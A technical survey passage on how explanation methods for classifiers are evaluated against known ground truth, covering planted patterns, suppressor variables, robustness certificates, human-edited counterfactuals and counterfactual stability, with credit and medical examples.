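Planting a pattern that predicts the label perfectly does not guarantee that the classifier will use it. One earlier dataset paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds, and its makers assumed that a classifier trained on it would use only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that such a classifier could do well with the background alone or with the animal alone.

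Their remedy is to spoil the original labels first. In the X-ray example, they would keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a timestamp to every image whose new label is "cancer". A classifier that ignores the timestamp can then have an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5, tumours no longer predict the labels at all, so any accuracy well above 50% must come from the timestamp.

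Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of similar bird species. They used five kinds of alteration, including watermarks, blurring and changes in brightness, and trained 100 classifiers with r = 0.5. 70% of the classifiers labelled more than 95% of the test photographs correctly. With 200 test photographs, the chance of getting at least 190 right by guessing is about 1 in 10^44, so these classifiers were certainly using the alterations.

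A good explanation should therefore have assigned nearly all the importance to the altered region. None of the five explainers did so consistently. When the region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP, the best of them, assigned it 69% of the importance on average, compared with about 40% for random scores. Explainers also tended to do better when a watermark was present than when the classifier was relying on its absence.

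The results for text were more extreme. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were random, the classifiers could only reach their accuracy of more than 97% by using the articles. Many people explain a network's output by its attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a text. Articles received 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Some networks first select a few words and then classify the review from those alone, and nearly all of these selected the articles almost perfectly. But when the reviews also contained articles unrelated to the label, these networks often selected some of those too.

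However, this design does not account for the fact that pixels unrelated to the label can still help a classifier. For example, a classifier can better recognise that someone has darkened one patch of a photograph by comparing the patch with its surroundings. An explanation that gives the surrounding pixels some importance is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Features that help without being related to the label

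Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both.

Suppose the marker reads 1 in ill women and −1 in healthy women, and men's readings are 2 higher. Half of the patients are men, and half of each sex is ill.

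| Patient | Marker | Sex (man = 1, woman = 0) | Score = marker − 2 × sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill man | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy man | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ill woman | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy woman | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A marker reading of 1 is ambiguous, because healthy men and ill women both have it. A classifier that uses only the marker can classify at most 75% of patients correctly, and one that uses only sex about 50%. The score in the last column is positive for every ill patient and negative for every healthy one. It gives sex twice as much weight as the marker, although sex is unrelated to the disease, because this removes the variation in the marker that is unrelated to the disease.

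Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived a general formula for two features with normally distributed noise. Let s₁ be the standard deviation of the noise in the informative feature, s₂ that of the suppressor, and c the correlation between the two noises. The weights of the best possible classifier then satisfy

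w₂/w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂.

The suppressor's weight is zero only if c = 0. With c = −0.8, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.39, its weight is about twice that of the informative feature.

They also showed that many explainers give the suppressor some importance, including LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues. For the healthy man in the table, the shortest step to the decision boundary raises his marker by 0.2 and lowers his "sex" by 0.4. If the search must keep sex at 0 or 1, it can return a woman with the same marker reading, 1, whom the classifier labels ill. That label is correct, and the counterfactual is justified in Laugel and colleagues' sense, because the records contain ill women with exactly this reading. But a clinician who saw it could easily conclude, wrongly, that women are more prone to the disease.

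Shapley values have the same problem. For this man, the interventional version attributes the answer "healthy" entirely to his sex, because his marker reading is exactly average. The observational version attributes it equally to his sex and the marker.

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. By this standard, an explanation that gives sex any importance is wrong. One method that meets the standard calculates the covariance between each feature and the classifier's score. In the table, this covariance is 1 for the marker and 0 for sex. Unlike the weights, the covariance depends on the training data as well as the classifier.

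To test more methods, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each containing 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The pixels related to the label were all on the left, and a strong disturbance affected the top left and top right corners. The right half contained no information about the label by itself, but a classifier could use the top right corner to cancel the disturbance in the top left. The researchers scored each method on how reliably it ranked pixels related to the label above the others, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME scored around 0.6, while the covariance method scored close to 1.

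This comparison uses the rule that produced the labels, not the rule that the classifier learned. If an explanation of the medical classifier left out sex, it could not explain why the classifier treats a man and a woman with the same reading differently. Anyone who thinks an explanation should be judged only by how well it describes the classifier would therefore call it incomplete. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which features influence a classifier can be useful for debugging. Their warning is about people who take "important" to mean "related to the disease", as many readers probably would.

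The standard used by Wilming and colleagues can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is set at random. Neither switch alone is associated with the lamp, so neither would count as important, although together they determine whether it is on. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that such data need a different definition.

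### When the classifier does not use the planted pattern

A more general objection comes from research on graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. Testers often plant a small group of linked nodes, called a motif, and reward explanations that identify it. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected that the network may reach the right label without using the motif, in which case a faithful explanation gets a bad score.

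*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes three ways such tests can mislead. A network that must distinguish motif A from motif B can detect only B and answer "A" whenever B is missing. No explainer could then find A in the network's reasoning, because the network doesn't use it. The network may also have learned the task badly. Finally, an explainer can do well by accident, for instance by always selecting the nearest nodes, without examining the network at all.

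Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found what looks like a real case. In one standard benchmark, graphs in the first class contain a "house" of five nodes, and graphs in the second contain a ring of five. Three kinds of network classified every graph correctly. For one network, GIN, the method integrated gradients produced explanations that matched the house perfectly, scoring 1 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For another, GESN, its explanations scored only 0.776.

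Fontanesi and colleagues then noticed a second rule that separates the classes. A house has six links and a ring has five, so the average number of links per node is 2.08 in the first class and exactly 2 in the second. They marked the nodes with more than three links as the right answer, because these raise the average. The score for GESN rose to 1, and the score for GIN fell to 0.412. The explainer had apparently been right about both networks, but the benchmark's original answer was wrong for GESN.

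The evidence is somewhat circular, because Fontanesi and colleagues used explanations to infer which rule each network had learned. A more direct test would add a link elsewhere in a graph with a ring, without creating a house, and check whether GESN's answer changes.

### Checking what the classifier uses

Zhou and colleagues' label flipping answers the objection by preventing a classifier from reaching high accuracy without using the planted pattern. High accuracy then shows that the classifier uses something about the pattern, but not which aspect of it. Planting a house, for example, also changes the average number of links, so a classifier could rely on either the house's shape or the number of links. Label flipping would have exposed this problem only if the designers had noticed that houses change the number of links.

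Another approach is to add or remove the pattern and see whether the classifier's output changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a classifier to estimate age groups. They then added the tag to images that the classifier had put in other groups, and considered the classifier to depend on the tag if more than 85% of these images moved to the pre-puberty group. For a normal classifier, used as a comparison, fewer than 10% moved.

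This test shows that the tag can change the classifier's answer, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignores the bones. Adebayo and colleagues still treat an explanation as ideal if it highlights only the tag, so they may give a lower score to an explanation that correctly includes some bone.

A third solution is to construct the classifier by hand, so that its rule is known exactly. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with handcrafted models. It argues that answers derived from the data are trustworthy only when the model is also handcrafted, because classifiers trained on the same data can learn different rules. But even when the rule is known exactly, it may be unclear how much credit each feature deserves. In the medical example, the weights are known to be 1 and −2, but the two versions of the Shapley value still assign different credit to the features for the healthy man.

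A test can also allow for several right answers. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) compare an explanation with every known valid answer and keep the best score. For example, either of two chemical groups attached to a carbon ring can be a valid reason to classify a molecule as likely to cause mutations. This method would have scored explanations of GESN fairly, but only after somebody had discovered the second rule. It could also give a high score to an explanation that matches a valid rule the network does not use.

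### Finding a signal that nobody has pointed out

Adebayo and colleagues mainly asked whether explanations help people who do not already suspect a problem. They measured how closely each explanation resembled one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table shows results for X-rays of hands and knees and for photographs of dogs, using two explainers that trace the classifier's output back to the pixels. A useful explainer should score high for the classifier that depends on the tag and low for the normal one.

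| Images | Gradient, depends on tag | Gradient, normal | Guided backpropagation, depends on tag | Guided backpropagation, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The explainers highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it as when the classifier depended on it, and in one case more strongly. A test using only the classifiers that depend on the tag would have made guided backpropagation look quite good. Both explainers did worse on a blurred background than on the tag.

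Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a classifier before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had received no warning about misleading signals, those who saw explanations gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, while those who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. The explanations may have made people more hesitant, but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who had received a warning, only those using TCAV gave it a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a classifier depends on a concept that the user chooses, so it helps most when the user already knows what to look for.

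*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting signals unknown to the user. The results with human participants are direct evidence only about whether people notice a signal, which is a different question from whether an explanation contains enough information to reveal it.

### Recent benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2026 still use the way the labels were made to infer what the classifier learned. *xaitimesynth* (2026) generates series of measurements over time, each with a short planted pattern that distinguishes the classes. It assumes that a classifier with high accuracy probably relies on this pattern if nothing else in the data separates the classes. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books.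 The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so highlighting them is an error. Both designs are reasonable, but a classifier might recognise a triangle by one corner, and an explanation that highlighted only that corner would miss most of the area counted as correct.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) makes tables with 20 features, of which only five affect the label in the simplest version. Each of three classes gets a score, a weighted sum of these five features plus a little noise, and the label is the class with the highest score. A feature's official importance for a class is its weight for that class times the distance of its value from the average, as a share of the total. The tests include only records that the network classifies correctly, about 921 of 1,000 in the simplest version.

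This formula can be wrong even as a description of how the labels were made. If a feature had a weight of 1.5 for all three classes, it would raise or lower all the scores equally and never affect which was highest, but the formula would still give it importance. Weights chosen at random will rarely be exactly equal, but they will sometimes be close.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for tabular data on similar grounds. Some define the right answer independently of the classifier, which may work differently, and others work only for particular kinds of explainer. The paper also describes a newer approach for images, which changes parts of a picture and works out their importance from how the classifier's predictions change. The resulting answer is closer to what the classifier does, but it depends on which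 changes the testers choose, much as Shapley values depend on how one fills in hidden features.

### From planted rules to real data

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that, on three datasets with accepted answers, explainers that matched the answers well also tended to do well on a second test, which measures whether the selected part of a graph is necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The second test needs no known answer, so the paper recommends it for real data. However, all three datasets have clear motifs, so this agreement is limited evidence about data without them. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* shows that networks designed to explain themselves can be accurate while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their labels, and that most measures of faithfulness can fail to detect this.

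There is some direct evidence that artificial tests are too easy. Agarwal and colleagues found that eight explainers were more faithful on artificial graphs than on real ones. Among the artificial graphs, the explainers did much better when the planted motif was a triangle than when it was the larger house motif. *AttributionLab* (2023) concedes that its artificial settings may seem primitive compared with networks trained on real data, and presents them as a laboratory for testing explainers before deployment.

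Counterfactual explanations are also difficult to test this way. Suppose label flipping has forced a classifier to use the timestamp on X-rays. The obvious counterfactual for an image labelled "cancer" is the same image without the timestamp. But a search for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer might instead find faint alterations elsewhere in the picture, as an adversarial attack would. A test based on the planted rule would mark this counterfactual as wrong, although the classifier does change its answer. This can happen even if the classifier is highly accurate on ordinary test images.

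Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before using an explainer that scores features on a real classifier. The hospital could add a faint artificial speckle to its own X-rays, flip labels so that a new classifier trained on them has to use the speckle, and check whether the explainer finds it. If the explainer misses the speckle, the physician has a good reason not to rely on it. If it finds the speckle, the result applies mainly to speckles of that kind, because even SHAP's performance in Zhou and colleagues' tests depended strongly on the type of alteration. The hospital should also run the explainer on a classifier that ignores the speckle, since the explainers that Adebayo and colleagues tested often highlighted a tag that had no influence on the classifier's answer.

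## Who can say what the true label of a changed input is

In a test with a planted speckle, the designers know the true label of any X-ray they could produce, because the speckle determines it. A hospital or a bank has labels only for the inputs in its dataset, and a counterfactual is usually a new input. Researchers have to label the counterfactual before they can tell whether the classifier is right about it. They do this by assuming that a small change keeps the label, by asking people, or by checking whether other classifiers agree.

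### A small change can alter the true label

Most research on adversarial examples assumes that every picture within some distance ε of a recorded 3 is also a 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make this assumption explicit by writing O(x) for the true label that people would give x. Anyone who calls every change of class within that distance a mistake is assuming that O(x′) = O(x). Where that assumption fails, there can be inputs with

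‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x).

These are invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true label changes but the classifier's output stays the same. In one, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but some classifiers still classify it as a 3.

The idea comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, who did not limit the size of the change. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards, from its internal numbers to a picture. Some of these numbers determine the class, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class numbers of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first.

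Small changes can have the same effect. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5. Most small changes disappear in this step, which makes the classifier very hard to attack in the usual way. But grey strokes just below the cut-off disappear too, so a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person can become the same black-and-white picture.

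To measure how often small changes alter the label, Tramèr and colleagues matched each of a set of test digits with the training digit of another class that came closest to it after a slight shift or rotation. They then altered the test digit to resemble its match, without using any classifier. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

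| Permitted change | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount (26 on average) | 55% | – |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

When changing a few pixels had changed a digit's label, an ordinary network gave the same label as the people 80% of the time. Five networks designed to resist adversarial changes did so only 27% to 58% of the time. Making these networks less sensitive to meaningless changes had apparently also made them less sensitive to changes that alter the label.

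To solve the problem, a better measure of distance would have to put every input closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A bank with such a measure could label any new applicant correctly by finding the nearest recorded case, so it would no longer need a classifier.

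This condition is hard to meet for income. If applicants repay only when they earn at least €35,000, those on €34,900 and €35,100 have different labels, while those on €35,100 and €60,000 have the same one. No ordinary distance between incomes puts the second pair closer together than the first. Measures that match human perception, like the one Zaher and colleagues use for images, may fail less often than pixel values, but they cannot establish the label of a particular x′.

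### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Some classifiers come with a robustness certificate, a mathematical proof that their answer stays the same for every input within ε of a given one. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87%, meaning that for 87% of the test digits, it was guaranteed to keep giving the dataset's label if every pixel changed by up to 0.4.

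On the 100 digits that the program altered within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the people 12% of the time, which is about chance for ten classes. The proof correctly guarantees that the prediction stays the same within the certified distance, but if the true label changes within that distance, the prediction must be wrong somewhere.

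Ordinary test data did not reveal this. The digits in the standard collection are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of it might not contain their altered digits. The collection also contains misleading patterns that small changes cannot remove. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit in the collection is an 8, but is presumably of little use for recognising 8s in general. Such patterns can give a classifier a high certified accuracy for the wrong reason. Ilyas and colleagues studied the opposite kind, which are fragile. Training on shifted and rotated digits brought the networks closer to human judgement, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

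Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that trying to certify a classifier around every input is futile. Suppose we move from a refused applicant to an approved one in steps shorter than ε. If no step could change the classifier's answer, both applicants would get the same answer. So if such steps can connect a classifier's inputs and it uses more than one class, it must lack a certificate around some input. Counterfactuals are especially likely to lack one because they lie at the decision boundary, where almost any distance is too large to certify.

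A certificate for the original applicant can even make her explanation worse. Suppose a lender's classifier refuses an applicant who earns €33,000, and the refusal is certified to stay the same if her income changes by up to €5,000. The nearest counterfactual, where she would get the loan, must then be above €38,000. If people who earn €35,000 or more repay their loans, the certificate covers wrong refusals between €35,000 and €38,000, and the explanation makes an income requirement that is too high look well supported.

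### Asking people

People can avoid having to label a changed input by choosing the label first and then changing the input to fit it. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones and positive reviews as negative ones. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers read all the rewritten reviews and rejected about 2%, mostly because they still expressed the old opinion or were spam.

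They then trained classifiers on about 1,700 original reviews, on the rewritten versions, or on both. The table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine that uses word frequencies and of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
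| Rewritten | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| Twice as many originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The word-based classifier labeled about 80% of ordinary reviews correctly, but it did no better than guessing on reviews that people had edited to change the opinion while leaving most of the text alone. Training it on twice as many ordinary reviews barely helped. This is partly because, in the original data, words such as "horror" are associated with negative reviews and words such as "romantic" with positive ones. The editors left such words in place, so these words no longer predicted the label when the original and edited reviews were combined.

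Two workers rewrote each review. Of the places that at least one of them changed, both changed only about 26% on average, and 16% in the longest reviews. People can therefore agree on the label of a changed text without agreeing on what had to change, so a single human rewrite is a poor standard for judging a counterfactual explanation.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts edit test items from ten language datasets and called the results contrast sets. The experts were often the people who had made the dataset. In one task, a classifier has to decide whether a picture shows "two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs" face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the description false. The experts worked without looking at any classifier's answers, so that the edits would not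 be tailored to one classifier's faults.

Gardner and colleagues tested one of the best models of the time on each dataset. All ten scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited items. They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right. For the task with the dogs, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and consistency was only 30.1%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%.

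To check whether the edited items were harder or badly labelled, researchers who had not made the edits labelled items from four of the datasets. On film reviews, they matched the official labels 94.3% of the time for the original reviews and 93.9% for the edited ones, so the edits had hardly made the labels less reliable. On one reading task, however, their score fell by 6.8 points. Even on the film reviews, they disagreed with the official labels about roughly one review in seventeen, edited or not.

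Contrast sets have only what Gardner and colleagues call "negative predictive power". They can reveal that a classifier is wrong near a test item, but a perfect score doesn't show that it is right on edits nobody tried. A later paper, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), describes a related gap in training data, where workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the features that matter. The unchanged features then appear with both labels, and a classifier may learn to ignore them. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues generated looser rewrites by machine, with larger edits, and in some settings these improved classifiers more than human rewrites did. This is evidence that the machine rewrites are useful for training, but it doesn't show whether each label was right.

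People also make larger changes to images than the usual search does. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies in which people made counterfactual explanations for handwritten digits and simple drawings that a classifier had got wrong. The studies compared these with the output of four explainers, including Wachter and colleagues' search. People made meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class, rather than minimal edits.

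Delaney and colleagues call the human images "ground truth", but these images do not show what the classifier uses, and neither do the regions that people mark in pictures. The finding helps explain why people find their own counterfactuals easy to label, since everyone agrees on the label of a typical 9 but not on the labels of many inputs at a decision boundary.

None of these human-made inputs supplies the label of the x′ that an explainer returns. To get that label, somebody has to show x′ itself to people, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their altered digits. This is practical for pictures and short texts. Gardner and colleagues' experts needed one to three minutes to edit most items, and labelling an item should take less time.

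### Classifiers that disagree about a counterfactual

When asking people is too slow or expensive, a lender could check whether other classifiers give x′ the same class. Two classifiers can do equally well on test data and still disagree about x′. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens between neural networks that differ only in trivial ways.

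For each of six tabular datasets, they trained a network and calculated counterfactuals for it with several methods. They then trained 100 more networks with different random starting weights, and another 100 with the same starting weights but one training record removed. Their measure is the invalidation rate, the share of retrained networks that put a counterfactual x′ in a different class from the original network:

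IV(x′) = P(f_new(x′) ≠ f(x′)).

The table shows average rates for networks with different starting weights. Black and colleagues used PGD, a standard adversarial attack, to find counterfactuals. The last two rows are for their own method, Stable Neighbor Search.

| Method | German Credit | Taiwanese credit | Seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual (straight-line distance) | 56% | 72% | 77% |
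| PGD | 61% | 24% | 94% |
| Search near the data (Pawelczyk and colleagues) | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Closest counterfactual, then stable search | 6% | 4% | 13% |
| PGD, then stable search | 12% | 11% | 16% |

Removing a single record was often enough to cause disagreement. It invalidated an average of 28% of the PGD counterfactuals on German Credit and 94% on the seizure data.

These rates show that many of the networks must be wrong, even though nobody has labelled the counterfactuals. Suppose 61 of 100 networks refuse a hypothetical applicant and 39 approve her. If she has a true label, at least 39 of the networks are wrong, whichever label it is. We should expect some disagreement, because counterfactuals lie at the original network's boundary and retraining moves the boundary a little. But a rate of 94% means that other networks rarely gave the same answers as the original, much as Nakkiran's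 adversarial examples fooled their target and hardly any other network.

Stable Neighbor Search starts from an existing counterfactual and looks within a fixed distance for the x′ that maximises

∫₀¹ σ(t·x′) dt,

where σ is the network's confidence in the desired class. The integral averages this confidence along the line from an input of all zeros to x′, and the program approximates it with ten points. It is a cheap way of finding places where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. Black and colleagues link these two properties to stability with a theorem about retraining a network's last layer, though the theorem does not itself limit the invalidation rate.

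The stable counterfactuals require people to change more. On German Credit, the average distance from the original applicant rose from 1.02 to 3.03 when Black and colleagues applied their search to the PGD counterfactuals. Distance alone does not make a counterfactual stable, however. Across the six datasets, it accounted for at most 17% of the variation in invalidation rates, because moving an input away from one boundary of a neural network can bring it closer to another.

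A bank has good reason to prefer stable counterfactuals, since it may retrain its classifier before the applicant returns. Agreement among classifiers is also some evidence that an answer is right, because it rules out the quirks of a single classifier. But it is strong evidence only if the classifiers make their mistakes independently. Five classifiers that each mislabel 20% of such inputs would all be wrong on only 0.03% of them if their mistakes were independent, but on the full 20% if their mistakes all came from the same bad records.

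Tramèr and colleagues' digits show that different networks can make the same mistakes. On digits whose label had changed after shifts of up to 0.3 per pixel, the six networks agreed with people 33%, 19%, 14%, 5%, 0% and 0% of the time. Even if no two networks were right about the same digit, together they were right about only 71% of the digits, so all six were wrong about at least 29%. These networks had different designs and training methods, while Black and colleagues' networks differed only in their random start or in one record. A hundred networks that similar could all approve people earning €30,000 because the same borrower was wrongly recorded as having repaid.

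### Inputs without a label and outcomes that nobody can annotate

Sometimes people cannot supply a label either. Tramèr and colleagues allow for this by letting O(x) be a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label. Some of their altered digits came close to this class. Of the 100 digits with a few changed pixels, they report that 55 got a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 had no label that reached 70% agreement. These counts add up to 107, so at least one must be wrong, but in any case a noticeable share of the digits had no clear label. The 70% threshold is also a choice, and a stricter one would leave more digits without a clear label.

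When classes are more subjective, the true label of even an unchanged input can be unclear. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), people labelled texts by emotion and did not agree strongly. The study therefore used each person's own final labels as that person's ground truth, so the same classifier answer could be right for one user and wrong for another.

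Freiesleben describes a misclassification as a mistake relative to the label a human expert would assign. This standard is difficult to apply when the label is whether a borrower repays. A loan officer who looks at a hypothetical applicant earning €29,000 can decide whether to approve her, but no one can tell from the form whether she would repay.

The bank's records are of limited help because they contain repayment outcomes only for people who received loans. For the case at €33,000 that the lender calls "correctly refused", either somebody lent to this person anyway, perhaps before the current classifier existed, or "correctly" means only that a loan officer agreed with the refusal.

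The entries on a loan application also don't determine whether the applicant will repay. Two identical pictures of a 3 have the same label, but one of two applicants with identical forms may repay while the other defaults. For a hypothetical applicant, labelled data could therefore establish at most the repayment rate among people like her. If the rate at an income of €29,000 is around 80%, the lender would have to make about 250 loans to people with that income to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

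The lender would also have to decide what repayment rate is high enough. If 82% of people on €29,000 repay, approving them is right for a lender that breaks even at 80% but wrong for one that needs 85%, even though the borrowers are the same.

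## Whether better explainers or better classifiers remove the conflict

A lender that cannot establish whether its classifier is right about a hypothetical applicant on €29,000 could try to avoid describing such applicants. It could restrict its explainer to realistic inputs, or retrain the classifier until the closest input in another class is usually realistic. Restricting the explainer is easier, but may hide what is wrong with the classifier. In tests, retraining has brought faithful and realistic explanations closer together, though it has often made the classifier somewhat less accurate.

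### Paths through recorded cases

An early method that researchers still build on is FACE. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, objected that the closest counterfactual may describe somebody unlike anyone in the data, or somebody the applicant has no gradual way of becoming. A low-skilled mortgage applicant, for example, may be unable to double her salary without first learning new skills. FACE therefore chooses its counterfactuals from the recorded cases, in four steps:

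1. Link every two recorded cases that are at most ε apart, leaving out links that nobody could follow, such as one that makes a person younger.
2. Give each link a cost, −log p̂(m) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, where m is the midpoint between the two cases and p̂(m), a number between 0 and 1, estimates how dense the data are there.
3. Select as possible targets the cases in dense areas that the classifier puts in the desired class with enough confidence (at least 75% in the experiments).
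4. Find the cheapest path from the applicant to a target.

A direct link of length 2 across a sparse area with p̂ = 0.01 has a weight of 2 × 4.6 = 9.2. Two links of length 1.5 through an area with p̂ = 0.5 have a total weight of 2 × 1.5 × 0.69 = 2.1, so FACE chooses the longer path. On handwritten digits, it turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of other recorded 0s. Apart from two such digits, Poyiadzi and colleagues tested it only on artificial data, and they left open whether its paths match the changes people actually make.

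For the applicant on €26,000, FACE would find a path through the recorded refusal at €33,000 to the approval at €38,000, provided that ε is at least €7,000. She would learn that she could get the loan with €12,000 more, although the classifier would approve her with €3,000 more. With a smaller ε, FACE would find no path and return nothing.

Recorded cases have known true labels, so the lender could also require that the classifier label the target correctly, which FACE does not check. Every counterfactual would then be a correctly classified training example, and so justified in Laugel and colleagues' sense. But this would be true for any classifier, however many unsupported pockets it had, so the explanations would no longer reveal those pockets.

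FACE also has practical limits. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used only a fraction of its data because a standard version needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records, reaching 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 borrowers. As *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) notes, users often estimate the density along a link from its midpoint alone, so they can miss a region without data elsewhere on the link.

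### Searching with an image generator

Recorded pictures are usually too far apart to serve as small changes to one another. Many explainers for images therefore search the short codes from which a generator draws realistic pictures, much as C-CHVAE does for tables. Goldwasser and Hooker describe one of the simplest versions. An encoder finds the code z for the original picture, and the generator G turns codes back into pictures. The program then repeats

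z ← z + η ∇_z f(G(z)),

where f is the classifier's score for the desired class, ∇_z gives the change to the code that raises this score fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The program stops when the score reaches a chosen target. The formula has no penalty for distance, so the picture stays close to the original only because the search starts there and stops early.

They first tried this on a digit classifier with 97% accuracy, using a generator with codes of 64 numbers. The changes are easy to interpret. A 4 became a 9 when its left prong curled over, and a 0 became an 8 when its middle narrowed and a bar appeared across it. In another example, the classifier had mistaken a 6 for a 0, and the search corrected the answer by lengthening the stroke at the top left. An ordinary search in pixel space would probably have returned an almost identical 6.

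They then used StyleGAN3, a much larger generator, on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They trained four classifiers, which correctly labelled 91% of test pictures for smiling, 90% for gender, 87% for youth and 80% for attractiveness. The altered faces look realistic. In one, a woman the classifier had labelled young has whiter hair and less makeup than in the original.

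Goldwasser and Hooker write that their counterfactuals are "only as good as the generative model they utilize". The generator could not faithfully reproduce some of the original photographs, and changed the person's eyes, hair or profile before the search for a counterfactual began. They also summarised each change using a list of attributes, such as lipstick or wavy hair. One counterfactual for the gender classifier gave the person shorter hair, but the summary left this out because hair length was not on the list. They did not test whether the classifiers rely on the features that changed.

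### What a generator can hide

A search through codes can find only changes that the generator can draw. Suppose a classifier's score for "smiling" equals the curve of the mouth plus ten times the strength of a faint speckle, and a picture needs five more points to be classified as smiling. The smallest change to these two features that adds five points strengthens the speckle by about 0.5 and hardly moves the mouth. If the generator cannot produce the speckle, the search must increase the curve of the mouth by 5 instead. The resulting picture has a convincing smile and changes the classifier's answer, but it doesn't show that the speckle counts ten times as much as the mouth.

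Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. A user cannot easily tell whether a change reflects the classifier, the generator or the search. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) reports that explainers that aim for realism often give explanations that do not match the classifier's decision logic.

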